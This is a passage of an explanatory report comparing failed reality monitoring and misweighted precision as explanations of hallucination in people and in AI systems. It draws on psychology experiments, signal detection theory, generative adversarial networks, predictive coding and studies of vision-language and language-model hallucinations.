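# Failed reality monitoring and misweighted precision as rival causes of hallucination in machines

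## What does it mean to say that a person or a machine hallucinates?

A hallucination is a perception-like state that presents something as there when no corresponding stimulus is present. Hearing voices is the best-known kind. Psychiatrists treat it as a key symptom of schizophrenia, but *I’m whispering a white Christmas* (Scott and Leung, 2025) reports that about 9.6% of people with no known psychological problem hear voices too. Engineers also say that an artificial system hallucinates, for example when a model describes an object that isn't in a photograph or a chatbot invents a date of birth. Psychology and neuroscience offer two main theories of how hallucinations arise in people, and each describes a fault that could in principle exist in an artificial network.

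Scott and Leung recruited 42 women, all native speakers of Arabic. Each woman saw a word on a screen, then listened to 35 seconds of masking sound through headphones and had to press the space bar whenever she heard the word. The sound was either a babble of about thirty voices, which the experimenters had checked for the target words, or random noise with the same average spectrum. The word was never played, and the experimenters had warned the women that it might not occur. The women still pressed the bar, more often during babble than during noise, and none reported at the debriefing that she had realised the words were absent. Some presses may reflect a wish to oblige the experimenter, but that would not explain why the women pressed more often during babble.

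One explanation is that reality monitoring fails. The listener says the word in inner speech, or remembers its sound. This signal is ordinary, but a separate process that should mark it as her own wrongly labels it as real.

The other explanation is misweighted precision. The instructions lead the listener to expect a word, and her auditory system gives that expectation too much weight relative to the sound reaching her ears, so the percept itself is wrong.

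Scott and Leung think we don't always have to choose between these explanations, since the word in inner speech may itself supply the expectation.

### Illusions, images and mistakes

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, the handbook of American psychiatry, describes hallucinations as vivid, involuntary, perception-like experiences "that occur without an external stimulus". A strict reading excludes the women in the experiment, who were listening to babble. In 1988, the psychologists Peter Slade and Richard Bentall proposed a broader wording, in which the experience occurs without an *appropriate* stimulus. The phrase "no corresponding stimulus" follows their wording, because babble is a stimulus but does not correspond to the word the listener hears.

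The broader wording blurs the border between hallucination and illusion. In an illusion, an object is present but looks or sounds different from what it is. Suppose an experimenter replaces one speech sound in a recorded word with a cough. Most listeners hear the word as complete and cannot tell where the cough fell. This can be described either as misperceiving the cough or as hearing a speech sound that is absent. Dolcini (2025), in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, points out that the distinction often breaks down in the clinic too, where the same patient may see things that are not there on one occasion and see real things wrongly on another. The border can mostly stay blurry here, because both theories cover cases on either side of it.

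The content of a hallucination seems to be present in the world, which distinguishes it from mental imagery, even when the imagery is vivid or involuntary. When Young and colleagues asked people in 1987 to imagine sounds and sights, many reported vivid sensory experiences, but none took them for real. *Perceptual reality monitoring* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) describes people with hyperphantasia, who have extremely strong mental images but still experience them as imagined. The intrusive images of post-traumatic stress are involuntary, yet people still recognise them as their own. A person who hallucinates something may not believe that it is present. Someone who has taken a drug, for example, may see a thing as real while knowing that the drug produced it.

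Misclassification is simpler than hallucination. A walker who mistakes a wolf for a dog at dusk has mislabeled an animal that is there, and so has an image classifier that makes the same error, whereas either could hallucinate a dog without any animal being there.

Dijkstra and colleagues sort several of these cases by where a sensory experience comes from and where the person thinks it comes from.

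| True source | Attributed to the outside world | Attributed to oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Outside world | Veridical perception | Perky effect |
| Oneself | Hallucination, dreaming | Mental imagery, working memory, episodic memory |

The Perky effect, which Mary Cheves West Perky described in 1910, is the reverse of hallucination. People who are imagining an object fail to notice a picture of the same object that an experimenter is showing them, but only when the picture is near the threshold of visibility. They correctly take a stronger picture as real. The table sorts outcomes but doesn't show what caused them. An experience that starts inside the head can end up in the "outside world" column because a judgement about it went wrong, or because the experience was too much like perception.

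### Counting false alarms

Experimenters cannot observe a percept directly, so they count reports, usually analysing them with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that a listener trying to detect a word in noise has some amount of internal evidence for the word on each trial. This evidence is greater on average when a word is present, but noise alone sometimes produces a lot of it. The listener answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. A "yes" to a real word is a hit, and a "yes" to noise alone is a false alarm.

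Two numbers summarise a listener. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the evidence separates words from noise. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the listener requires. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means reluctance to report a word, and a negative c means readiness. Take three invented listeners who each hear 50 trials with a faint word and 50 with noise alone:

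| Listener | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| B | 45 | 18 | 1.64 | −0.46 |
| C | 32 | 18 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

B and C make the same number of false alarms for different reasons, so the count alone doesn't distinguish them. B tells words from noise about as well as A does but needs less evidence to report a word. C has a neutral criterion but is poor at telling words from noise.

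We can't tell from the two numbers why B's criterion is low. The cause might be a lax reality monitor, a strong expectation of speech, or a habit of pressing the button when in doubt, without hallucinating at all.

### From misremembered words to misheard voices

The idea of a reality monitor began in the study of memory. Marcia Johnson and John Bransford read people short stories, including one about a spy who throws a secret document into a fireplace. Many later claimed to have heard that the spy burned the document, though the story didn't say so. In her column *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson recalls that she kept wondering what stops people from fabricating everything if their minds construct so much.

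In 1981, she and Carol Raye set out a framework for how people tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones, which they called "reality monitoring". Its starting point is that experiences carry no tag marking them as real or imagined, as the Cambridge psychologist Jon Simons explains in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017). People have to judge from the features of the memory. Rich perceptual detail suggests an event, and traces of mental effort suggest a thought. Johnson and Raye's experiments supported this. When the experimenter supplied the first letter of a word, so that it came to mind with little effort, people more often said afterwards that the experimenter had spoken the word.

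Others then applied the idea to hallucination. Ralph Hoffman argued in 1986 that hallucinated voices are ordinary verbal images that feel unintended, so people attribute them to someone else. Bentall proposed a more general bias in telling self-generated events from perceived ones, and Chris Frith attributed hallucinations to a fault in inner speech.

Bentall, Baker and Havers (1991) tested the hypothesis directly in *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations*. They compared 22 patients who were hearing voices, 16 patients with delusions but no history of hallucination, and 22 healthy people. Participants answered easy and hard clues ("Think of a fruit beginning with T") and listened to other words that the experimenter read out. A week later they had to say where each word had come from. Healthy people attributed 26% of their own easy answers to the experimenter but only 8% of their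 hard ones, so the effort of answering a hard clue apparently helped them recognise the answer as their own. The patients with delusions showed a similar drop, from 26% to 10%, but the rate for the hallucinating patients fell only from 31% to 26%. The two patient groups did not differ in overall accuracy, which suggests that the hallucinating patients had a bias towards outside sources rather than a generally worse memory. However, the experiment tested memory after a week, while people who hallucinate hear voices in the present. Dijkstra and colleagues are among those who have since applied reality monitoring to perception as it happens.

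In signal detection terms, Bentall and colleagues expected hallucinators to have a lower criterion and normal sensitivity, like listener B. Bentall and Slade had found this pattern in students and in patients in 1985. More recently, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, asked 92 healthy people to tell degraded speech from a scrambled version that contains no audible words. With the clearest sounds, people who scored high on a questionnaire about odd perceptions had a lower criterion than low scorers (−0.22 against 0.02), but they also had lower sensitivity (1.57 against 1.88), so a shift in bias alone does not describe how they differed.

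### Perception as a guess about causes

The theory of misweighted precision has a nineteenth-century precursor. Hermann von Helmholtz observed that the image on the retina is ambiguous, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image. He concluded that seeing involves unconscious inference from stored knowledge. In *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, the British vision psychologist Richard Gregory took what he calls a small step further and described perceptions as hypotheses about what is out there.

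In the modern version of this inference, the brain has a generative model, which can simulate the sensory data a given cause would produce, such as the sound of the word "door" behind a hiss. It also has a prior, which is what it expects before the current evidence arrives. The percept is the best compromise between prior and evidence, with each weighted by its reliability. This reliability is called precision and is defined as the inverse of variance. The evidence dominates on a clear telephone line, but the prior should count for more on a bad one, and this is how people follow conversations in noisy rooms. *Perceptual distortions and deceptions* treats both illusions and hallucinations as possible results of getting these weights wrong.

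Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly sends predictions towards the senses and uses the mismatch, called prediction error, to revise them. Early work that applied these theories to psychosis attributed hallucinations to priors with too much precision, according to *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis*. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* also describes a proposal that priors are too weak, so that the brain fails to damp down the sensory effects of its own inner speech. In this report, the strong-prior version is the rival to failed reality monitoring.

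The two traditions have always shared some questions. Gregory (1998), a founder of the inference school, supposed in *Brainy mind* that perception might be as much as 90% memory, and then asked the monitoring question of how anyone distinguishes the present moment from memory and anticipation. He suggested that conscious sensations flag the present.

### Two things that "machine hallucination" can mean

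A machine hallucinates when its output or internal state presents as real or true something that its input does not support. The machine need not experience anything to meet this definition, which covers two different errors.

The first is perceptual. A system that takes in images or sound represents a stimulus that is absent. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, traces the AI use of the word to computer vision, where image generators produced distorted or invented objects, before it spread to text. The clearest current examples come from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models questions about pictures without providing the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Miah, Haque and colleagues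 (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found rates between 57% and 75% across 14 models when the relevant image was missing.

Asadi and colleagues call this a "mirage" and reserve "hallucination" for invented details in a picture the model did receive. On the definition used here, both are perceptual machine hallucinations, and the mirage is the purer case. Some definitions are much wider. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) counts any content that the image does not support, including a miscount of visible objects or a misread sign. These are errors about things that are present, so they are closer to the walker's wolf than to a voice in noise.

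The second kind of error is a factual one, in which a language model states a falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. No stimulus is missing here, because the model was never meant to perceive one. Even the word "input" must be broadened to include the text the model learned from, since the question doesn't contain the correct birthday either.

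*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses critics who call "hallucination" a misnomer because the word means a false perception and these models do not perceive. This objection is strong when the word is applied to factual errors, but weaker when a model receives an image and reports an object that isn't in it, whatever one thinks about machine experience.

Both theories of hallucination began as explanations of perception, so extending them to factual errors takes an argument. The evidence and the prior are easy to identify in a vision-language model: the image is the evidence, and what the model would say from text statistics alone is the prior. In the birthday example, it is unclear what would count as evidence. Kalai and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model answered two or three, although the word contains one, so its answer contradicted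 evidence in the prompt.

Another explanation of factual errors needs neither a monitor nor a misweighted prior. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model has little to generalise from when one appears only once in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. They argue that later training does not fix this because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. Their proof uses a classifier that sorts valid statements from errors, which may look like a reality monitor. But the classifier is a mathematical device that applies a cut-off to the model's own probabilities, and the proof does not require a separate process inside the network. Explaining a false birthday by a failed monitor would therefore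 require finding that process first, while explaining it by misweighted precision would require identifying the evidence that the model underweighted.

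## How would a failed reality monitor produce a hallucination?

The most developed account of a monitor for perception is perceptual reality monitoring theory, which the cognitive neuroscientist Hakwan Lau set out in a 2019 preprint and in his 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*. It is primarily a theory of consciousness. Suppose a woman's visual system contains a first-order representation of a red dot, meaning a state that represents something in the world. On Lau's view, she consciously sees the dot only if her brain also represents that state as "a reliable reflection of the external world right now", a phrase that Closer to Truth's *Lau’s Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes from the preprint. Ordinary sensory activity can therefore lead to a hallucination if her brain wrongly represents it as reliable.

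### Why a brain would need a monitor

Sensory neurons fire for many reasons besides the presence of the things they represent. Michel's chapter on Lau's view, *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, begins with noise. Cells that respond to faces sometimes fire as fast with no face in view as they do when one is present. Memory can also activate sensory neurons. If someone memorises five objects and then doesn't see them for ten seconds, researchers can still read the objects' identities and locations from activity in her visual areas. Expectation can activate the representation of a stimulus before the stimulus appears.

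In each of these cases, the person should not believe that the thing is in front of her. So similar activity must sometimes lead to a belief and sometimes not, and Michel concludes that some mechanism must operate between perception and belief. He calls it the discriminator, or perceptual reality monitor.

John Locke proposed something like this mechanism in the seventeenth century, and his critics asked why it should be separate from the senses when the check could be built into them. Lau replies in the Big Think essay *The consciousness battle* that the brain reuses its perceptual neurons. Cells that fire when a person sees a cat also fire when she imagines or remembers one, so their firing alone does not reveal its cause. This is a good argument for having a check somewhere, but a weaker one for a separate organ, since a simple threshold on signal strength at the end of the visual system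 could do part of the job.

Michel thinks the monitor combines several cues. The most important is probably the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far current activity rises above its usual background level. To use this cue, the monitor must track the background or, more plausibly, rely on an assumption about it. A second cue is control, because signals that change with a person's intentions are more likely to be internal. Control is not enough on its own, since people also change what they see by moving their eyes. A third cue is predictability, because internal signals that arise without being intended are usually less predictable than signals from outside.

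### A pointer and a label

In Michel's hypothesis, the monitor sends the rest of the mind a pointer, a concept borrowed from computer science. A pointer is a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying the information. If today's date is stored at address 100, a pointer to 100 refers to the date, and a program can follow the pointer to read it.

Suppose that activity at address 101 in the visual system represents a red dot. The monitor outputs a pointer to 101 and a label for how reliably that activity reflects the present world. In effect, the label marks the activity as either a true picture of present surroundings or something the brain produced itself. The output contains nothing about redness or dots. The system that forms beliefs follows the pointer, finds the representation of a red dot, and becomes strongly disposed to believe that a red dot is there.

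This disposition is stubborn. Lau's example is a stage magician who vanishes. The audience knows that he is hiding somewhere, but he still seems to have disappeared. Ordinary evidence is easier to dismiss. If five friends say it is raining and one website shows no rain, most people dismiss the website. Stubbornness would explain why a hallucination can go on seeming real to someone who knows that it is one, because the label persists even when it conflicts with the person's other beliefs.

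Michel imagines a robot with colour sensors, a monitor and a general system for forming beliefs. Noise activates the red sensor, and the monitor labels the activity as reflecting the world. The robot might then report that it knows nothing red is present but still has the urge to believe that something is. This is a perceptual hallucination by the definition used for machines, whether or not the robot experiences anything. In Michel's second case, someone makes the monitor "blind" to certain signals. The robot then forms no perceptual beliefs about what they represent, even though its sensors still respond.

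### The adversarial version

Lau compares the monitor to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced this kind of machine-learning system, in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of cats, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given picture is real rather than generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to make more accurate estimates and the generator to produce more pictures that pass as real.

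Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, develops the comparison into a model of perception, though he calls his discussion of the brain "rampantly speculative". In his model the discriminator receives pairs. Each pair contains sensory data, x, and a hidden cause that would explain the data, z. The pairs come from two pathways:

- The feedforward pathway starts from real sensory data and infers a cause. Call the distribution of these pairs r(x, z), for real.
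- The feedback pathway starts from a cause drawn from the prior and simulates the data it would produce. Call the distribution of these pairs s(x, z), for simulated.

Gershman uses the letter G for both distributions, which makes his formula for the best discriminator ambiguous. Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarially Learned Inference*, the machine-learning paper he borrows from, keep the two apart. In the notation above, with D(x, z) for the discriminator's estimate that a pair is real, the objective is

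min over G, max over D: E_r[log D(x, z)] + E_s[log(1 − D(x, z))].

E_r and E_s are averages over real and simulated pairs, respectively, and G now stands only for the two pathways that training adjusts. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real pairs a high probability, and the second is high when it gives simulated pairs a low probability.

To find the best possible discriminator, hold the pathways fixed and consider a single pair (x, z). It contributes r log D + s log(1 − D) to the objective. The slope of this expression with respect to D is r/D − s/(1 − D), which is zero when

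D* = r / (r + s).

Because the logarithm curves downwards, this point is a maximum. If a pair turns up three times as often in reality as in simulation, the best estimate is 0.75.

If the simulations are perfect, r = s everywhere, so D* is one half for every pair and the discriminator performs at chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved for the original version that the generator reaches its optimum only at this point.

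This result makes a failed monitor harder to diagnose. Even a monitor that works as well as possible cannot tell imagination from perception when imagined signals resemble perceived ones too closely, so errors about reality are not enough to show that the monitor is at fault. A useful monitor also needs either imagination that falls short of perception or some further cue, such as a record of what the person intended to imagine.

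Gershman thinks people's simulations are convincing in some places and poor in others. People seem to see detailed wallpaper at the edge of their vision, where their eyes register little detail. They may be just as sure that the wallpaper continues behind their heads, but they do not seem to see it there. On his account, the discriminator accepts the simulation of the edge and rejects the simulation of what lies behind them.

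### What happens to the discriminator after training

Engineers usually want the generator's pictures and have no use for the discriminator's estimates after training. *Discriminator optimal transport* (2019) notes that they often discard the discriminator at that point. A generative adversarial network in ordinary use therefore has no reality monitor to disable, so nobody could make it hallucinate that way.

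Some engineers do keep the discriminator after training. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) points out that the discriminator falls to chance only under very strict assumptions, and that a real one may still hold useful information when training stops. The method uses this information to filter the generator's samples. The discriminator then sits roughly where Lau places the monitor, between a source of signals and whatever uses them.

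However, a discriminator needs the right training to keep working. *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021) examines this problem in networks that mark out regions of an image. Late in training, nearly everything the discriminator receives looks realistic, yet half of it is labelled real and half fake. The discriminator may then lose the ability to recognise unrealistic examples. The remedy is to keep supplying corrupted examples, labelled as fake, until training ends. If a brain's monitor learned this way, it too would need a steady supply of poor imitations. Faint everyday imagery might provide them, but that is a guess.

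The comparison has two further weaknesses. First, an engineer knows which pictures came from the generator and can label them correctly during training, whereas a brain would need another source of correct labels. Deliberate imagining might provide one, because the person's intention marks the result as self-generated. Second, the discriminator measures resemblance to real data, while a reality monitor has to establish whether the world is causing a signal now. An accurate memory of yesterday's breakfast resembles real data, but the monitor should not label it as present.

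### Four ways for a monitor to fail

Suppose that the monitor receives only the strength of each first-order signal and labels a signal as real when it exceeds a reality threshold. Let imagined signals have strengths that follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let perceived signals follow N(2,1). With the threshold at 1, halfway between the means, the monitor labels 16% of imagined signals and 84% of perceived signals as real. If the two kinds of signal are equally common, the best discriminator for a signal of strength u is

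D*(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 2u)),

which equals one half exactly at u = 1. The numbers are invented, but they show how differently a monitor can go wrong.

| State of the monitor | Imagined signals labelled real | Perceived signals labelled real |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy: separation 2, threshold 1 | 16% | 84% |
| Lowered threshold: separation 2, threshold 0 | 50% | 98% |
| Lost sensitivity: separation 1, threshold 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
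| Output stuck on "real" | 100% | 100% |
| Silent | none | none |

If the monitor's threshold for calling a signal real drops, it still separates real from imagined signals as well as before, with d′ at 2. But when the criterion c falls from 0 to −1, half of all imagined signals now pass as real. The person also misses fewer real stimuli, so she should be better at noticing faint sights and sounds.

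The same figures appear if the threshold stays at 1 and every signal, imagined or perceived, becomes one unit stronger. Michel suggests that something like this happens in healthy people. The excitability of the visual cortex fluctuates, and people give more false alarms when it is high just before a trial. In other tasks, they also report clearer vision and greater confidence then, without being more accurate. Michel proposes that the monitor works as if the background were constant and fails to adjust when it changes.

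**Lost sensitivity.** Halving the separation between the means, with the threshold moved to the new midpoint, reduces d′ to 1. Doubling both standard deviations, with the original means and threshold, has the same effect. In either case, the monitor accepts 31% of imagined signals and rejects 31% of perceived ones. A person with this fault should therefore hallucinate more often and also more often mistake real stimuli for her own imagination, as people do in the Perky effect. A lowered threshold would make the second error rarer, so experimenters can distinguish the two faults by counting both kinds of error.

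A monitor whose output is **stuck on "real"** labels every memory, image and expectation it receives as perception. The label then carries no information about a signal's source. People probably have this failure in mind when they picture a broken monitor producing hallucinations.

The monitor could fall silent, producing no output. On Michel's account, this would stop all first-order content, including imagined signals, from reaching the belief system, which receives that content by following the monitor's pointer. If a fault prevented activity representing a red dot from engaging the monitor, the person would not consciously see the dot or be disposed to believe in it, even with a real dot in front of her. Removing the monitor should therefore abolish conscious perception, including hallucination.

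Lau explains blindsight this way. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond accurately to things they deny seeing, which Lau attributes to first-order representations without the higher-order one. Michel describes a less complete failure, in which the damage weakens both signals and noise but the monitor is still set for the old noise level. In the example, if all signals fall by two units and the threshold stays at 1, the monitor labels only 16% of perceived signals as real, although d′ is still 2.

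The prediction about silence depends on what the belief system does by default. Michel's monitor has to approve a signal before it can produce a belief. A monitor could instead only veto, with the belief system accepting every signal unless the monitor marks it as internal. Removing that kind of monitor would cause hallucinations, just as an output stuck on "real" would. Michel describes the monitor's main function as preventing internal signals from having the effects of external ones, which would suit a veto, but his argument about the missing pointer requires approval. Any test that removes a suspected monitor from a network must first establish which design the network has.

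### Errors that begin before the monitor

More vivid imagery can cause errors that look like those of a failed monitor, even when the monitor is healthy. If the mean strength of imagined signals rises from 0 to 1 while the threshold stays at 1, the monitor labels 50% of imagined signals as real, the same share as when the threshold fell to 0. In these figures, the two cases differ only in the share of perceived signals labelled real, which is 84% with more vivid imagery and 98% with the lower threshold.

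Hyperphantasia seems to be associated with hallucinations, as expected from this simple model. But Dijkstra and colleagues describe people with hyperphantasia who still experience their images as imagined. Perhaps their thresholds are higher, or perhaps the monitor also uses other cues, as Michel proposes. Suppose that a second, independent cue separates imagined from perceived signals as well as the first does. The best combination of the two has a separation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. A threshold halfway between the means then mislabels 8% of imagined signals as perceived, compared with 16% for one cue. Losing one cue would therefore double the rate of false labels, but the monitor would still catch most imagined signals. This might happen to a person who no longer registered that she intended her own inner speech.

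Gershman's explanation of delusions, which are firmly held false beliefs, requires a fault in the monitor and another in the processing that comes before it. In the Capgras delusion, a patient believes that impostors have replaced his relatives. One common explanation is that familiar faces no longer produce the usual bodily response, so his wife looks right but feels like a stranger. However, some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, also lack this response, as measured by skin conductance, but do not develop the delusion. "Two-factor" theorists conclude that a delusion requires both abnormal content and a failure to evaluate it properly.

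In Gershman's model, the abnormal content comes from a damaged generator, which produces improbable data and interpretations. An impaired discriminator then accepts them. A person with only a damaged generator would have strange experiences but reject them. The model implies that someone with only an impaired discriminator would accept ordinary imaginings as real.

Gershman suggests that the framework may extend to hallucinations, but he does not work out whether they too require both faults. They seem not to, since an ordinary sentence in inner speech, wrongly labelled, would be enough to produce a hallucinated voice. An abnormal generator may still help to explain why some voices say such strange or hostile things.

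### What a damaged monitor would do to learning

If the brain trains its generative model against a discriminator, damage to the discriminator should have a delayed effect as well as an immediate one. Gershman predicts that the damage will systematically distort learning, because the brain will treat imagined stimuli as real data. The generator should then start producing unrealistic samples. He proposes testing this by measuring how well patients with prefrontal damage or schizophrenia learn statistical regularities.

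The prediction depends on the kind of damage. Under the adversarial objective, training moves the generator toward simulations that the discriminator would score higher. A discriminator stuck on "real" gives every simulation the same score, so the generator would stop learning from it but would not become worse. Distortion requires either a discriminator whose scores still vary but in the wrong way, or a brain that stores accepted simulations among its records of real events. Gershman's wording suggests the second possibility.

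This prediction separates the adversarial model from the wider theory. Michel's monitor could have innate, fixed rules and play no part in learning, in which case damage to it would change only labels. It is also unclear how a brain could carry out adversarial training. Gershman says it is an open problem which biologically plausible learning rules could optimise the objective.

### Objections to the theory

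Many critics have attacked the theory as an account of consciousness. Some find it too intellectual, since infants and animals seem to be conscious without reflecting on their own minds. *Consciousness and Metacognition (II)*, a set of lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, gives the usual reply that the monitoring is automatic and happens below the level of thought. The monitor uses a pointer with a label, which is far simpler than a thought about one's own experience.

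The philosopher Ned Block's work on infants under about eleven months suggests a harder case. These infants look at a red disc on a green background, so they see colour, but they show no surprise when a red disc passes behind a screen and comes out green. Block concludes that they see colours consciously without having the concepts that would make those colours available to the rest of the mind. If some conscious states are not available in this way, that would count against a theory that makes consciousness depend on a monitor's output. Jacob Beck replies that infants may have a concept but fail to use it in one task. They learn to track objects by colour after two or three training sessions, which suggests that they had the concepts all along.

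It is reasonable to set this dispute aside for machines, because a machine hallucination requires no experience, but it is harder to do so for people. A monitor could control what people believe and report even if consciousness depends on something else. But a hallucination is a perception-like state, and if the monitor affects only judgement, its failure would give someone a false belief about a mental image and leave the image unchanged. Phillips and Brown (2022), reviewing *In Consciousness We Trust*, find Lau's discussion of the edge of vision ambiguous about whether the monitor affects judgement or experience. People may have a poor experience there and wrongly judge it to be rich, or a lenient monitor may make the experience itself rich. The theory explains hallucination as a perception-like state only on the second reading.

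Conscious imagery is a problem for the theory too. A person who pictures an apple is conscious of the image but does not believe that an apple is there. If a signal must be labelled "real" to become conscious, the image should be convincing. If a signal labelled "imagined" can also become conscious, the monitor has to do more than approve or reject signals. Phillips and Brown note that it would need to distinguish memory, imagination, noise and perception, and they ask whether one decision in one system could do this. A defender could reply that an image is somewhat convincing at first but that other knowledge quickly overrides it. The difference between vivid imagery and hallucination would then be one of degree, which fits the association between hyperphantasia and hallucinations.

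Phillips and Brown also object that Lau leaves the mechanism underspecified. He places the monitor in the prefrontal cortex and compares it to a discriminator, but says little about its computations. It is also unclear whether the monitor labels single neurons, populations of neurons or a whole level of the visual system. Gershman's objective addresses part of this objection by giving the monitor a precise task, and experiments on people may address another part. Nakamura and Lau (2025) report in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* that Dijkstra and colleagues have found signals in one visual area that higher regions monitor when people decide whether a stimulus is real.

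How the monitor decides which representations to label "real" is also open to question. Peters, in *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, criticises a version of the theory in which only one first-order representation can be labelled "real" at a time. Under a strict version of that rule, a hallucinated voice should replace whatever else the person could hear. If several representations can be labelled "real" at once, the person can hear the voice along with the sounds of the room.

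Phillips and Brown also ask how animals with no prefrontal cortex avoid acting on sensory noise, since their sensory neurons are presumably as noisy as ours. If these animals filter the noise in some other way, humans might too, which weakens the case for a prefrontal monitor. Lau could reply that other tissue, or an artificial network, can do the same work, because he defines the monitor by what it does rather than what it is made of. But a monitor defined this way is harder to locate, and so harder to damage on purpose.

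There may be no clear line between the monitor and what it monitors. Birch (2022), in *Theories of consciousness*, observes that in Lau's theory the higher level only tags sensory content as current and reliable, without representing it again. He argues that the distinction between first-order and higher-order theories has become too blurred to be much use. *Perceptual reality monitoring as higher-order inference on sensory precision* also blurs the boundary between the two rival theories of hallucination, by treating judgements of reality as evaluations of sensory precision. A monitor of that kind would estimate the same quantity that the rival theory says the brain misjudges.

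## How would misweighted precision produce a hallucination?

According to the theory of misweighted precision, a person can hallucinate because her brain misjudges the reliability of either its expectations or the evidence from her senses. The brain always combines the two, and this misjudgment makes the percept wrong before any later check. She can therefore hallucinate without mistaking where a signal came from.

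### How an estimate settles

In *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, Bogacz (2017) explains the process with an imaginary animal that has one light receptor and must judge the size of a piece of food. Larger pieces reflect more light, but the receptor is noisy, so the animal also uses what it has learned about the usual size of food.

The animal first assumes that the piece of food is the usual size, and its nervous system uses this estimate to predict how much light should arrive. The receptor registers a different amount. The difference, divided by the variance of the receptor's noise, is the sensory prediction error, which is sent upward and moves the estimate toward a size that fits the light better. As the estimate moves away from the usual size, a second error grows, equal to that gap divided by the variance of food sizes. This error pulls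 the estimate back, and the estimate settles where their effects balance. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a more reliable source has more influence on the estimate.

In Bogacz's example, the usual size is 3, the light intensity is 2, light increases with the square of size, and both variances are 1. The light alone would suggest a size of about 1.4, but the estimate settles at about 1.6.

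The mathematics is simpler if the input measures the quantity directly. Let μ be the prior mean, x the input, π_p and π_s the precisions of the prior and the sensory evidence, and m the current estimate. Then

rate of change of m = π_p(μ − m) + π_s(x − m).

The estimate stops moving when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

m = (π_p μ + π_s x) / (π_p + π_s).

The animal's estimate is an average of expectation and input, weighted by their precisions. The estimate's own precision is the sum π_p + π_s, which measures how certain the animal should be of it.

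In Bogacz's network of very simple units, one unit holds the estimate and two others compute the errors. Each error unit inhibits itself through a connection whose strength equals the relevant variance, so a stronger connection means a smaller error signal. These connections therefore determine precision, and changing one would be enough to misweight it.

The animal can also learn these strengths from experience. Under Bogacz's learning rule, the variance assigned to the prior moves toward the average squared gap between the estimates and the prior mean. An overly precise prior could therefore persist, because if it keeps every estimate close to the prior mean, the gaps stay small and so does the variance.

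### Two faults with the same estimate

Suppose a listener expects a tone through her headphones, but they are silent. If 1 stands for a tone of the expected loudness and 0 for silence, the prior mean is 1 and the input is 0.

| Listener | Prior precision | Sensory precision | Estimate | Total precision | Chance that loudness exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 5 | 25% |
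| Prior too precise | 16 | 4 | 0.8 | 20 | 91% |
| Evidence underweighted | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 63% |

The last column gives the chance as the listener's brain would calculate it, from a normal curve centred on the estimate. Raising the precision of the prior to 16 moves the estimate from 0.2 to 0.8, and so does cutting the precision of the evidence to 0.25. The two faulty listeners would give the same estimate for any input, because the estimate depends only on the ratio of the precisions. An experimenter who asked only how loud the tone was could not tell the two listeners apart.

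The two faults produce estimates that differ in certainty, so confidence ratings might distinguish them. Evidence from another sense would too. Suppose the listener can also see a sound meter that reads 0, and her brain gives that reading a precision of 4. Her estimate then falls to 0.19 if her brain underweighted hearing, but only to 0.67 if its prior was too precise.

Precision adds weight to an expectation but doesn't supply its content. If the listener expected silence, her estimate would be 0 however precise her prior was.

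A false percept also doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. If the headphones were so noisy that the true precision of the evidence was 0.25, an estimate of 0.8 would be the best guess available. A fault exists only when the precision the brain assigns differs from the real reliability of the source. *Accounting for the phenomenology and varieties of auditory verbal hallucination* (Wilkinson, 2014) describes such assignments as second-order predictions, which can be wrong like any others. In a crowded bar, a person's brain gives more weight to sounds that match her friend's lip movements and less to other sounds. On this view, paying attention to something means raising the precision assigned to signals from it. A brain that expected the wrong amount of ambiguity would set these weights badly everywhere.

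### Strong priors

Corlett, Horga and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations and Strong Priors*, attribute hallucinations to overly precise priors. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which people learn to expect a stimulus and then perceive it when it is absent. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* describes the proposed steps. Repeated pairing of two stimuli makes the prior more precise. When one later appears alone, the absence of the other causes a prediction error, but the prior outweighs it, and the person perceives what she expected.

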